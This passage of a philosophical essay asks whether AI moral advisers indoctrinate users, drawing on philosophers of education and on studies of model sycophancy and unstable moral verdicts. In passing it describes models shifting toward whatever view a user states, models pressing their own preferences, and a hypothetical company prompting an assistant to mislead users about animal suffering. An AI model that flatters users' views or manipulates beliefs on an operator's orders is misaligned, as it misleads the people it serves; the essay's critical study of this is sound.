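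Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the company intends. One reason it gives is that training a model in a narrow habit often changes its behaviour much more widely. A model taught always to recommend professional help, for example, might generalise into one that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. As in Casement's slavery lesson, the learner would pick up something the teacher did not intend to teach.

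#### Businesses and governments

A business that builds a product on someone else's model adds its own instructions, which its customers normally do not see. Suppose that a meat company runs a recipe assistant and instructs it to assure anyone who asks that farm animals do not suffer, and to steer anyone who persists back to cooking. The company wants users to hold a belief that no evidence will disturb, which is White's third aim almost word for word, and its written instructions prove that intent. Anthropic ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness to the businesses that use Claude, so Claude ought to refuse. If a model complied, the company would be indoctrinating users with the model as its tool. The developer's share of the blame would depend on how easy it had made this.

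Governments have begun to make their own demands. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily find out about them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

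The word "intentionally" brings the intention criterion into the rules for public purchasing. A developer that deliberately trained its model to condemn meat could be in breach, while one whose model picked up the same leaning from its data would apparently not be, at least under that clause. The exception for judgements that users can find out about addresses a different wrong, concealment. The order is also less neutral than its wording suggests, since its example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", a target of one side in a current political dispute. But it tells developers what to leave out of a model and does not list beliefs that users should come to hold.

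China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power. A rule about output does not by itself show an intention to shape beliefs, and many countries ban some of the same content, such as incitement to ethnic hatred. But White pointed out that an indoctrinator does not have to equip people against counter-arguments if he can arrange for them never to meet any, as the Soviet authorities did by discouraging travel abroad. If a state requires every chatbot to favour its political values, and also controls what else people can read, that is fairly good evidence that it wants people to keep those values whatever the arguments against them. The state's intention then counts, even if the engineers who carry out the rule only want to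 keep their licence.

#### The model, or nobody

The intention could be the model's own. The Cosmos Institute cites research suggesting that models from several developers have stable preferences that affect their behavior. A model might therefore press a view on users that none of its developers chose. It is unclear whether this would count as intention. Hare's educator hopes for disagreement and is pleased when it comes, but nobody knows whether a language model can hope or be pleased.

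White's test of a teacher does not depend on answering that question. The woman can tell her adviser that the hens on her grandmother's farm seem perfectly content, and see whether it considers the point or finds a way round it. But the test can mislead. White assumed that a teacher who gives way to a pupil's objection has listened to it. Tennant and colleagues found that models tend to shift towards whatever view the user states, so an adviser may give way to a bad objection as readily as to a good one. Giving way for that reason would show neither respect for her judgement nor a plan to override it.

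Even if a model showed a very clear pattern of pressing one view, the developer that produced its preferences would be responsible for their effect on users. Parents and schools do not excuse a tutor's employer because the tutor had ideas of his own, if the employer trained him and could have listened to his lessons. The model's preferences may still matter for other reasons.

In some cases there may be no suitable intention, as when training enlarges a lean in the way Liu and colleagues found. The philosophers I. M. M. Gregory and R. G. Woods met a similar difficulty in 1970. They described an uncommitted teacher who does not wish to instil any belief, but whose position gives his words an authority and a purpose he may be quite unaware of. To supply the missing intention, they were tempted to speak of "the intentions of society", although they disliked the phrase. They were right to dislike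 it, because a society does not usually have a single aim, and inventing one hides the fact that nobody has the intention the criterion requires.

In *Illumination or Indoctrination?*, Reimers and Guo (2026) raise the possibility that researchers who use language models for their work are being indoctrinated. The idea came up in their conversation with Google's Gemini, and they disagree about whether such use necessarily indoctrinates. If it does, the cause is presumably how these systems work and not anybody's plan. This could not be indoctrination on Hare's, White's or Snook's account, because each makes intention a necessary condition. Someone who thinks it could be is relying on one of the other criteria.

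### A developer that foresees the shift

Suppose a developer tests a model before release and finds that people who discuss meat with it become more likely to think eating meat is wrong. The developer wanted a model that gives good answers and did not aim for this effect, but it releases the model anyway.

Hare and White would have to say that the developer is not indoctrinating anyone, because it is not trying to stop people thinking or to make any belief unshakable. Snook's wider notion of intention includes results that are foreseen, but his indoctrinator foresees that pupils will believe something regardless of the evidence. The developer has foreseen only that people's views will change, which also happens when they hear a good argument. If the users in the test could still take a good reply seriously, there is no ground for complaint under the intention criterion.

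The verdict changes if the tests also show that users stop listening to the other side. Suppose this happens because the model never mentions the better objections, and the developer could correct that. On Snook's definition, the developer then intends to close users' minds even though it has no wish to, just as his pacifist is answerable for the weapons. This seems right, because a company that knows how its product affects people's judgement is responsible for that effect even if it was aiming at something else.

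Snook exempted a teacher's unconscious influence on children because some influence is unavoidable. A developer cannot use that reason to excuse a particular fault that it has found and could remove, just as a teacher cannot use it to excuse a habit of laughing at children who disagree.

Many developers will know less than this one. A Cosmos Institute writer reports asking Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether Claude leaves its users better able to think without it. Clark said that the company had not measured this, though he thought Claude could help by prompting people to develop their own views. This is a critic's account of a conversation, and the effect would be difficult to measure. But Snook's rule gives developers a bad incentive not to look for such effects, because a developer that does not look has foreseen nothing. This is a strong reason to count what a developer could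 reasonably have found out.

Snook's worry about effects that are merely foreseeable also has less force here than in a school. A teacher with thirty pupils cannot find out how her manner affects them compared with someone else's, but a developer can try two versions of a model on thousands of volunteers and ask them a month later what they think and why. Anthropic acknowledged the danger in general terms in its January 2026 document, warning that a model that nudges so many people at once could affect society far more than any single person could. After researchers published experiments reporting lasting changes in people's moral views following brief conversations with a chatbot, no large developer could claim to be unaware of the possibility.

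Whether the developer of the woman's adviser has wronged her depends only partly on what it intended. Expecting her to be persuaded is not in itself wrong. But if the developer knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, that its model would leave her unable to weigh a good case for eating meat, then its good intentions reduce the blame without removing it. To apply this standard, we must be able to distinguish someone who has changed her mind from someone who can no longer consider opposing arguments, and we can't do that by examining the developer's intentions.

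## Which moral claims may be taught as settled

Whatever the developer intended, someone may object to what the adviser told the woman about meat because nobody knows whether eating meat is wrong, so nobody should teach an answer as though they knew it. Under the content criterion, teaching becomes indoctrination because of the kind of claim being taught.

### Doctrines

The English philosopher Antony Flew thought that to indoctrinate is to implant doctrines. Peterson (2008), in *Indoctrination in education*, quotes his description of doctrines as beliefs that are "if not false, at least not by any ordinary standards known to be true". For Flew, doctrines also express an ideology, and religious doctrines were his clearest examples. He would not call a teacher who drills the multiplication table into a class an indoctrinator, even if she teaches badly. This fits ordinary usage, and Ranalli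 describes the view that indoctrination is the teaching of an ideology as popular.

Philosophers found it hard to define a doctrine. J. P. White pointed out that a claim can be impossible to verify without being a doctrine. Nobody can show whether Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister, sneezed ten times on 10 August 1886, but a teacher who told her class that he did would hardly be teaching a doctrine. Flew admitted that he could not satisfactorily describe the beliefs he had in mind. Tasos Kazepides nevertheless held that content alone determines whether teaching is indoctrination. All parents get small children to believe, without evidence, that cars do not grow out of the earth, and he did not want to call that indoctrination.

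Peterson replies by imagining two teachers teaching about papal infallibility. One presents it as beyond question and allows only objections that stay within Catholic belief. The other explains what the claim means to people inside and outside the Church, and why some believe it and others do not. Only the first teacher is indoctrinating, even though both are teaching about a doctrine.

A teacher can also indoctrinate people into a truth. The University of Florida's *What Is Indoctrination?* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a Darwinist re-education centre. The inmates wake at dawn to recite *The Origin of Species*, loudspeakers play *The Descent of Man* at night, and anyone who raises a doubt has to scrub the latrines. After two years the inmates leave as fervent believers. Evolution is about as well supported as anything in biology, so on Flew's account the guards have not indoctrinated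 anyone, though he could still accuse them of something else, such as cruelty. But the guards have also damaged the way the inmates form and revise beliefs. The inmates would believe the Book of Genesis just as fervently if the loudspeakers had played that instead, and if biologists found a serious mistake in Darwin, the inmates would be the last to accept it.

Content therefore cannot define indoctrination, but it is hard to ignore altogether. Most people would worry more about a teacher who tells a class that abortion is murder than about one who says that murder is wrong, even if both speak in the same tone. The philosopher of education Michael Hand (2018) explains why in *Moral education and indoctrination*. He defines indoctrination by its outcome, which is that the learner holds beliefs that rest on something other than evidence and argument and hardly respond to counter-evidence. When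 the evidence allows more than one plausible reading, a teacher has no decisive argument, so if she is determined that her pupils will reach her answer, she has to cajole, bully or seduce them into it.

One step in this reasoning is too quick, because an argument can be good without being decisive. The woman who asked about meat may have changed her mind because of such an argument, without being cajoled. But Hand needs only the weaker claim that a teacher who presents all the good arguments on a contested question can't be sure everyone will reach the conclusion she wants. To make sure of it, she must leave out some of the arguments or pressure her students. In a review of Hand's work, Ferkany suggests that his account is also too narrow, because it covers only beliefs. It wouldn't cover an adviser that left the woman's opinions alone but described a slaughterhouse until bacon disgusted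 her.

### Atkinson's problem and three answers

Moral claims do badly under Flew's test. R. F. Atkinson raised this difficulty in the same debate in the 1960s. A teacher can instruct a class in arithmetic because there are agreed ways of checking the answers. If there is no agreed way to test whether moral claims are true, it is not clear that anyone can give moral instruction, and perhaps everyone who tries is indoctrinating. Teaching a child that stealing is wrong would then be the same sort of thing as teaching him that God hates the neighbours.

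#### Kohlberg: teach reasoning and leave out the conclusions

Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. He concluded that moral reasoning develops through as many as six stages in a fixed order. Small children think about punishment, older ones about what others expect and what the law requires, and a few adults reason from universal principles. A teacher who follows Kohlberg has pupils discuss a dilemma and hear reasoning one stage above their own. She does not tell them whether the man should steal the drug, and two pupils at the same stage may disagree about it.

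But ranking the stages already involves a moral view. A pupil who puts loyalty to her family first scores lower than one who reasons from impartial rights, and she might reasonably ask why. *Indoctrination and Contemporary Approaches to Moral Education* (1980), a Georgetown dissertation, suggests that Kohlberg's approach may be less free of indoctrination than he claimed. It proposes asking which sort of indoctrination is most acceptable instead of looking for a method with none. Kohlberg had moved some way in this direction by 1978, conceding that teachers must also teach moral content and advocate for it, and that this was partly indoctrination. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, rejects the claim that indoctrination is unavoidable.

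An AI adviser that followed Kohlberg's model would discuss the woman's reasons for eating meat without ever giving a verdict. That may be a good way to handle questions about eating meat, but it would be an odd way to respond to someone who asks whether he may beat his dog because he enjoys it.

#### Copp: morality has a test of truth

David Copp, who took up the question in "Moral education versus indoctrination" (2016), has long defended a theory on which moral claims can be true. People who live together tend to fall into conflict and let each other down, which he calls the problem of sociality, and a shared moral code makes both less likely. Roughly, on his theory, a moral claim is true if it follows from the code that would best serve the society's needs. If that is right, Atkinson's problem does not arise in its original form. A teacher who says that stealing is wrong can be passing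 on knowledge, and she can explain what makes it true.

The test can be hard to apply. Any society needs rules about theft, but it is much less obvious which rule about meat would serve a society best, or whether its needs include the welfare of its pigs. Copp's theory therefore allows moral instruction, but a teacher cannot use it to work out how much she can give.

#### Hand: teach what people need in order to live together

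Hand borrows the problem of sociality but leaves out the claim about truth. He asks whether someone with no moral commitments would have good reason to acquire some. A standard, in his terms, is anything an imperative can express, such as "Do not steal". A person subscribes to it if she intends to comply, habitually complies, and feels bad when she fails. Her subscription is moral if she also wants everybody else to comply and supports some kind of punishment for those who don't. Because she is then holding other people to the standard, Hand thinks she owes a sound justification for it.

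Hand bases his argument on three lasting features of human life. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so each has a reasonable chance of winning a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families. And there is not enough of everything to go round. Together these create a constant risk of conflict. Sympathy and self-interest do not reliably prevent it, so people also need the motive that moral commitment supplies. Hand's argument supports prohibitions on killing, causing harm, stealing, extorting, lying and cheating, and requirements to be fair, keep promises and help people in need. Teachers may teach these standards directively, because they can give a sound argument for them and need not resort to pressure. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand uses "moral inquiry" to mean lessons in which children investigate whether subscribing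 to such standards can be justified.

White imagined a pupil in one of these lessons who says that stealing sweets from the newsagent will not make society collapse. Hand answers that he does not expect anyone to think about society at the sweet counter. Her aversion to stealing should stop her there, and the argument is meant for calmer moments, when she wonders whether to keep that aversion. She might then decide only to pretend to have it and benefit from other people's honesty. Hand replies that the system would collapse if everyone did this, that it is very hard to keep up a lifelong pretence in front of one's own family, and that people usually care at least a little about those they would be cheating.

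The point about everyone doing it is weak, because a reason can be good even if it works only while most people ignore it. A driver who takes a back road to avoid traffic has such a reason. The appeal to sympathy is more persuasive, and Hand considers it the most important. It will not convince someone who has no sympathy at all, but it is hard to think of an argument that would.

Clayton and Stevens call the focus on reasonable disagreement a red herring. They also argue that justifying morality by the need to live together is in tension with the ban on indoctrination. This might be because, if morality exists to keep the peace, a society could do better by making children unable to doubt that stealing is wrong than by inviting them to examine the argument. Hand can reply that indoctrination is wrong because it harms the child's ability to think. But that reason does not come from the need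 to live together, so the problem of sociality alone cannot support his whole position.

### What reason leaves open and what people dispute

Hand's list of basic standards does not cover most of the moral questions people argue about. For these he uses the epistemic criterion, which he takes from Robert Dearden, an earlier philosopher of education. As Warnick and Smith explain it, a teacher should treat a question as controversial and stay neutral when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. When only one answer is reasonable, she may endorse it.

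The obvious alternative is to teach as open whatever people in fact dispute. According to Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a student guide to one of Hand's articles, Hand rejects this "behavioural criterion" because it counts too many questions as open. Some people deny that the earth is round, but nobody thinks a geography teacher should be neutral about that. Other philosophers use the public values of the state to decide what may be taught as settled, and want teachers to stay neutral on private matters. Hand replies that what people eat is also private, yet schools rightly encourage healthy eating.

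The epistemic and behavioural criteria give different answers about homosexuality. *The Ethics of Homosexuality* (Nobis, 2026) cites a survey in which about 39 per cent of Americans thought it wrong, so a teacher who goes by what people dispute would have to present both sides. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Nobis also notes that in some countries nearly everyone thinks homosexuality wrong. If disagreement were the test, teachers there could present its wrongness as settled, which seems to be a decisive objection to that test.

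Under Hand's rule, some progressive views may not be taught as settled. *Consent and mutuality in sex education* (Hand, 2022) considers a proposal that schools teach that sex must be mutual as well as consensual, with each partner trying to find out what can be known about the other. Hand agrees that consent is not enough, but thinks the mutuality standard is too controversial for schools to promote.

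#### Cruelty

Either criterion allows a teacher to say that it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is difficult to think of even a poor argument against it. But Hand's argument from living together does not obviously support it. His argument starts from the rough equality of human beings, which D'Olimpio finds problematic in *Moral Education within the social contract*. A cat is not roughly equal to a person and cannot take part in an agreement. Arguing that people who torture cats go on to hurt people would make the cat's pain irrelevant. Hand allows that there may be other good arguments for basic standards, and here he needs one, presumably based on the cat's suffering.

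The word "gratuitous" can also hide much disagreement. In *Against directive teaching in the moral CoI*, Sowey and Lockrobin argue that people who share a moral standard may still disagree about what its terms mean and how it applies to a particular case. For example, everyone condemns gratuitous cruelty to hens, but some people still buy battery-cage eggs because they are cheaper.

#### Meat

People dispute whether eating meat is wrong, so the question is open under the behavioural criterion. But in a village where nobody had ever questioned eating meat, a teacher could present it as morally acceptable until someone disagreed.

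The epistemic criterion requires looking at the arguments. Evidence can settle the adviser's claims about how farm animals suffer and whether the woman could eat well without meat, at least for most people. Few people would reject its principle against causing serious suffering for a small benefit. But someone who accepts all of this can still question whether a hen's suffering counts as much as a person's, whether one shopper causes any of it, and what follows about animals that have lived well. None of these doubts seems contrary to reason. So the overall question is open, although parts of it are not, and the adviser was wrong to answer with a plain yes. Warnick and Smith complain that supporters of the epistemic criterion overlook how many dimensions the matter has, and the question about meat supports their complaint.

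A convinced vegetarian might answer that these defences of meat are as weak as the arguments Hand dismissed in 2007. If she is right, the epistemic criterion permits her to teach a class of meat-eating children that eating meat is wrong, and only doubt about her own judgement would give her a reason to hold back. Sowey and Lockrobin think teachers should have considerable doubt about their judgement, because they are prone to motivated reasoning and to favouring their own side, and may pass on a bias without noticing. Hand says in *Directing moral inquiry* (2020) that teachers can reasonably be expected to sort justified standards from controversial ones, and he still defends the epistemic criterion in *Revisited* (2026). He may be right about a conscientious teacher who can discuss doubtful cases with colleagues, but AI developers are prone to the same biases, and their sorting errors reach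 far more people than one class.

#### Abortion

Abortion is an open question by both criteria in most Western countries. People dispute it fiercely, and informed people on each side take seriously some of the other side's arguments about when a human being acquires a right to life or what a woman may refuse to do with her body.

The criteria agree partly by luck. If nearly everyone in some country came to hold one view, the behavioural criterion would let teachers there present it as settled, even if nobody had produced a better argument for it. People in many countries use the same AI adviser, so a developer that followed this criterion would have to decide whose disagreement counts. It could apply the criterion separately in each country, but then a woman who asked about abortion at home and again on holiday might be told the first time that the question is open and the second time that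 it is settled.

### If there are no moral facts

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims are false because they presuppose objective values and no such values exist. If he was right, nearly all moral teaching counts as indoctrination under Flew's criterion, including the lesson that cruelty is wrong, and nobody could use the criterion to tell a good teacher from a bad one.

Moral scepticism is much less of a problem for the intention, method and outcome criteria. We can test whether a pupil can take a counter-argument seriously without first deciding whether he is right about eating meat. These criteria do depend on one moral claim, that it is wrong to leave someone unable to revise her beliefs. A thorough sceptic would have to stop calling that claim a fact, but she could still want to protect her own children from being left unable to revise theirs.

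Kohlberg needs the later stages of moral development to be better than the earlier ones. Without moral facts of some kind, the stages only describe the order in which people's moral thinking changes. He could say that people at the later stages handle conflicts more consistently, which may be true whether or not there are moral facts, but a consistent person can have terrible principles. Copp's account of moral instruction needs moral truths, though fairly modest ones that depend on what societies require in order to function. If there are no such truths, his account fails as it stands.

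Hand's argument holds up best. He says that morality is optional for human beings, and he offers only non-moral reasons for taking it up. He cites Mackie, among others, for the conditions that make morality necessary. White objects that Hand takes the value of survival for granted. Hand replies that people who ask why they should be moral don't doubt that they have reason to pursue what they want. This seems fair, since a girl who wonders why she should keep a promise is not usually wondering whether to stay alive. A teacher can use Hand's argument to show a class that everyone has good reason to support a ban on killing, but it does not establish whether killing is also wrong in some further sense.

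The epistemic criterion would still work without moral facts, but it would settle fewer questions. A teacher could use it to dismiss a racist view that depends on false biology or bad reasoning, but not the view of a consistent and well-informed fanatic. John Tillson, another of Hand's critics, would have children make their moral judgements and principles consistent with each other, and accepts that different children may end up with different systems. Hand objects that a child taught by her parents to be appalled by premarital sex may have perfectly coherent views, and that their coherence does nothing to justify them. An AI adviser that only helped users make their existing opinions consistent would be open to the same objection.

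### How steady the advisers' verdicts are

An adviser that teaches directively passes on whatever leanings it has. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared 21 models with a nationally representative sample of Americans who had answered the same questions for a study published in 2015. The models rated, from 0 to 4, how wrong the action was in each of 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, or a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders.

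The models ranked the different kinds of wrongdoing much as people did. But they were harsher than the Americans on failures of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience to authority and offences against sanctity, such as sexual acts that people find disgusting. American liberals differ from conservatives in roughly the same way. The largest gap concerned loyalty, and for almost every developer the bigger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because he had few questions and only one human sample. The models are now dated, and the human sample is about ten years older than the newest of them, so part of the gap may come from changes in Americans' moral views.

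A model that differs from the average American isn't necessarily mistaken. Under the epistemic criterion, the difference matters only if a reasonable person could give more weight to what the model plays down. Family loyalty seems a clear case. A grandmother's feelings about Sunday lunch count when someone is deciding whether to give up meat, even if they don't settle the matter.

Some verdicts are less predictable than a leaning, because they change when nothing morally important has changed. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each dispute in several ways that kept the core conflict, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather,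 altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is little more than noise, since verdicts changed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when the models got the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Varying the format of the task, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, made the most difference, with verdicts agreeing only 67.6 per cent of the time.

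Some of this is defensible. Anyone who hears about a quarrel from one of the people in it should allow for possible bias, which a neutral retelling makes unnecessary. It is harder to defend a verdict that changes depending on whether the explanation comes before or after it.

Tennant and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Remarks about the weather rightly made no difference to the models' judgements, but 10 to 24 per cent of the judgements changed when the simulated user gave the points for and against in two messages instead of one. The researchers compare this to claiming that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5, which is clearly a mistake even without seeing the reasoning.

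Both teams' results mostly concern hard cases. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in ambiguous disputes, particularly those where the model had blamed nobody. So the tests give little reason to think a model would change its verdict on torturing cats. They are much more relevant to eating meat, where an adviser's verdict could well depend on how the user describes the situation.

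Suppose the woman and her sister consult the same adviser, but one mentions the animals before the family's Sunday roast and the other mentions the roast first. The adviser tells one that eating meat is wrong and the other that it is fine, with a confident argument each time. The adviser has misled one of them if the question has a right answer, and both of them if reasoning can't settle it. An adviser whose verdicts depend on the order of the details should not present any answer to a contested question as settled. Even the convinced vegetarian should agree, because she can't rely on the adviser to give the answer she thinks is correct.

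Schools let people teach even though people are inconsistent too, but a teacher's view of bullying does not depend on which child's name comes up first. If she knew that her view on some other question did, she should keep that view to herself. She could still take the class through the arguments, just as someone who makes slips in arithmetic can teach a proof that the pupils can check. Similarly, the adviser can give the woman the arguments about meat to weigh, but it should not add a verdict that she may take for expert opinion.

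Training a model to give the same answer under every rewording would not justify letting it teach that answer as settled. Training can make a model repeat a bad answer as reliably as a good one, and the inmates of the Darwinist camp are also very consistent in what they say. Somebody has to assess the reasons for a claim separately from how often the model repeats it. A developer could do this in advance for a short list of basic standards like Hand's, and train the model not to give way on them. The claim that eating meat is wrong would not be on the list, though the model could still treat well-supported facts about how farm animals live as settled.

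## Whether the method bypasses the learner's reason

A teacher can be right to treat a claim as settled and still teach it badly. Suppose she tells a class that stealing is wrong, a boy asks why, and she gets the other children to laugh at him until he says he agrees. The ban on stealing is on Hand's list of basic standards, and she may sincerely want the boy to think for himself one day. She has still wronged him, and the method criterion explains how. Under this criterion, teaching is indoctrination if the teacher instils a belief by bypassing the pupil's capacity to weigh reasons.

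According to Merry, a teacher who indoctrinates denies other views a fair hearing or puts psychological pressure on her pupils, and her authority helps her succeed. An antiracist teacher, for example, can show her class how racism has harmed people, or make white pupils feel guilty about injustices they did not cause. Merry objects to the second method, although he has no doubt that racism is wrong.

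This criterion looks easy to apply to AI. A transcript shows whether the adviser gave the user arguments, flattered them or tried to frighten them, even though it doesn't show what the developer intended.

### The paradox of moral education

Hare held that parents' aims excused them for training small children without argument. Aims are irrelevant under the method criterion, so that excuse is unavailable. When a two-year-old bites her brother, her father sternly says "no" and takes her away from the table, repeating this each time until she no longer bites. If this counts as indoctrination, nearly every parent indoctrinates their children.

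Philosophers call this difficulty the paradox of moral education, after R. S. Peters's *Reason and Habit* (1974). Peters asked how children can "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition" (quoted in Harðarson, 2021, *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*). A child who has learned to obey without asking why has had no practice in asking why. Harðarson notes that this is not a logical paradox and calls it a dilemma for anyone who follows Aristotle. Aristotle thought that people acquire the ability to be guided by reason through habit, but he did not explain in detail how habit leads to autonomy.

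Vigani replies in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that the puzzle comes from misreading Aristotle. She argues that forming habits need not work against reflection and is part of how good people come to see situations correctly. For instance, a girl whose parents always have her share her sweets may get used to looking for whoever has none, and so notice something that she will later recognise as a reason. This seems right about sharing sweets, but a child can also get into the habit of never questioning her elders, so we still need a way to tell helpful habits from harmful ones.

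Parents pass on habits and also beliefs for which they give no evidence. Merry's example is a child who asks what happens when you die. Parents may say that God judges people, or that everyone is reborn according to their karma, and few describe brain waves and decomposition. Merry admits that both religious answers ask the child to bypass reason, but he thinks the parents are indoctrinating her only if they hope to make the belief unshakable. He also thinks they owe her some account of what other people believe, so that she can compare it with what they have told her.

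He therefore separates nonrational beliefs that contradict known evidence, such as the belief that people can walk through solid objects, from those that cannot be publicly tested, such as belief in reincarnation. He thinks a person can reasonably hold the second kind if she can reflect on why she holds it and listen to people who disagree.

Merry also cites Jim MacKenzie's point that much ordinary persuasion is nonrational. A parent who asks "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" is using guilt, but the question also directs the child's attention to a good reason. A single sentence can therefore engage the child's judgement and put pressure on her at the same time.

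### Pavel's case against drawing the line

The political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel thinks that difficulties like these cannot be overcome. In *The Limits of "Indoctrination" Talk* (Blog of the APA, January 2026), she asks what a primary school teacher may put on her classroom walls. An American flag with "In God We Trust" under it favours some views over others, and so does a flag that supports a particular social group. A teacher in Idaho was told to take down a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here", with drawings of raised hands in several skin tones, because some people considered it partisan. Bare walls also affect how children feel about school. No teacher could hold a balanced debate about every poster, and Pavel doubts that it makes sense to ask whether a seven-year-old is open-minded about her country's flag.

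University students can reason much better, but Pavel thinks the problem remains. A professor of political philosophy has to decide whether to assign Marx, and a student who takes only that course cannot judge the decision. Pavel's own first course shaped her idea of the subject and the direction of her life. She can defend the examined life with arguments about autonomy, but she suspects she chose to pursue it more because Socrates impressed her. Even the language of instruction influences students without argument. A teacher who had to justify every such influence would have to justify speaking English, and would need to teach Aristotle in Greek to avoid the biases of translation.

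Pavel concludes that any definition of indoctrination will condemn some influences that every education needs, and that trying to define it is "wrong-headed". She also thinks the attempt lets people avoid arguing about what schools should teach. Parents can call a book indoctrination, for example, without having to say what is wrong with it.

#### When training without reasons is excusable

Defenders of the method criterion can accept most of Pavel's examples if they stop treating every nonrational influence as suspect. George Sher and William Bennett, whom Merry quotes, argued in 1982 that most children do not respond to moral reasons alone, so a teacher does not violate their autonomy by adding a more effective influence. She may even instil a desire to act for good reasons. If parents use praise to make a boy want to be fair, he will later have a motive to listen when someone shows him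 that he has been unfair.

Merry accepts this provided the training does not hinder the child's later growth. Sher and Bennett want early training to clear away motives that compete with morality, but Merry warns that some of these may be reasons the child will need to make up her own mind. A girl whose parents trained her never to put herself first may need to consider doing so when she is thirty.

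We can therefore excuse nonrational training on two conditions. Reasons alone must be unable to teach the same thing, and the training must help the learner to criticise what she has learned, including the training itself. Learning a first language meets both conditions. A child cannot choose her first language on the evidence, and once she has it she can use it to argue with her teacher. The father of the biting toddler meets the first condition, and he will meet the second if he answers his daughter when she is old enough to ask why. The teacher who had the class laugh at the boy fails both. The boy had just asked for a reason, so giving him one might have worked, and after being laughed at he will probably not ask again.

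Pavel could answer that these conditions are not neutral, because we need a view of good education to decide which capacities are worth building. She notes that people would be less suspicious of a closed-minded attachment to individual liberty than of one to a religion. That is a fair complaint about how people apply the test, but it does not show that nobody should apply it. We can be sure that mocking a child's question bypasses his reason even if we cannot say whether a flag on the wall does.

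She is right that the test leaves much undecided. A teacher who meets both conditions must still choose between the flag and the sign with the hands and defend that choice on its merits.

#### Whether an adviser of adults has this excuse

The woman who asked about meat can follow an argument about how farm animals live, and making her feel ashamed of her lunch would not improve her judgement. On most moral questions, then, an AI that advises adults has neither of the excuses a parent has for bypassing a child's reason.

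The developer does have an excuse something like Pavel's, because an answer has to be in some language, begin with one point rather than another, and call the food "meat" or "dead animals". None of these choices is an argument, but all of them may influence the reader. The developer can plead necessity for choosing some wording, but not for choosing wording that sways people when a plainer version would inform them just as well.

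There are exceptions. A man who types that he is about to hit his son is in no state to weigh reasons, and an adviser may use whatever calms him down. Someone who has already decided to give up meat may ask for a stern reminder every Friday. The reminder pressures her, but it serves a judgement she made herself, and she can cancel it. The parent's excuse also applies more directly to a system for very young children, provided its developer can show that the children get better at questioning what it tells them.

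Apart from such cases, the adviser should try to change an adult's moral views only by giving her reasons. The woman's adviser did give her reasons, and it would satisfy the method criterion if we could be sure that those reasons were what changed her mind.

### Moral deference

People defer on a moral question when they adopt a view because someone said so, without seeing the reasons for it. A 2009 example from the philosopher Alison Hills involves nearly the same question as our running case. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Many philosophers find this troubling, although they would not object if Eleanor relied on her friend for advice about tax.

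Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys possible explanations for the unease about moral deference. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or perhaps nobody can pass it on just by telling. Deferring may damage one's character. Or the unease may be a mistake, and people may be right to trust a trustworthy source on morals as on anything else. The explanation most associated with Hills is that people should aim at moral understanding. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she takes this to be the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she cannot explain why, and she would have to ask again about leather shoes.

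Hills also connects understanding with virtue. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is her own moral compass and does not merely have access to one. A good adviser on a phone gives the phone's owner access to a compass. Another argument draws on Kant's view that morality requires us to act from duty, not just in line with it. As *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains, someone who does the right thing simply because she was told to does not meet this standard, but she could if she grasped the reasons.

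These arguments show that understanding is better than deference, but not that deference is bad. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes this objection and denies that people would do better to disregard moral testimony they know to be reliable. A man who stops hitting his dog because the vet told him it was wrong ought to have seen that for himself, but nobody would want him to keep hitting it until he did. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects instead that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it leaves out the part personal experience plays in understanding. Someone who has worked in a slaughterhouse may understand a good deal about killing animals but be poor at explaining it.

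A person can also listen to others without deferring to them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give a person moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential. If Eleanor's friend had talked the question through with her, Eleanor might have been able to explain the answer.

The woman's adviser is harder to classify because it gave her a verdict and its reasons together. Jones and Schroeter (2014) observe in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that people are less troubled when someone takes another's word that an act is wrong because it is unjust than when she takes another's word only that it is wrong. They therefore ask what happens when people also take moral reasons on trust. The woman may take the adviser's word that most farm animals suffer, as she would for any fact about farming, but Hills's complaint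 applies if she also takes its word that this suffering matters more than her dinner.

#### When it is rational to defer

Someone who defers may still be using her reason, as when she picks a doctor with a good record and follows his advice. So deference does not automatically fail the method criterion. Whether it does depends on how she decides whom to trust and how much.

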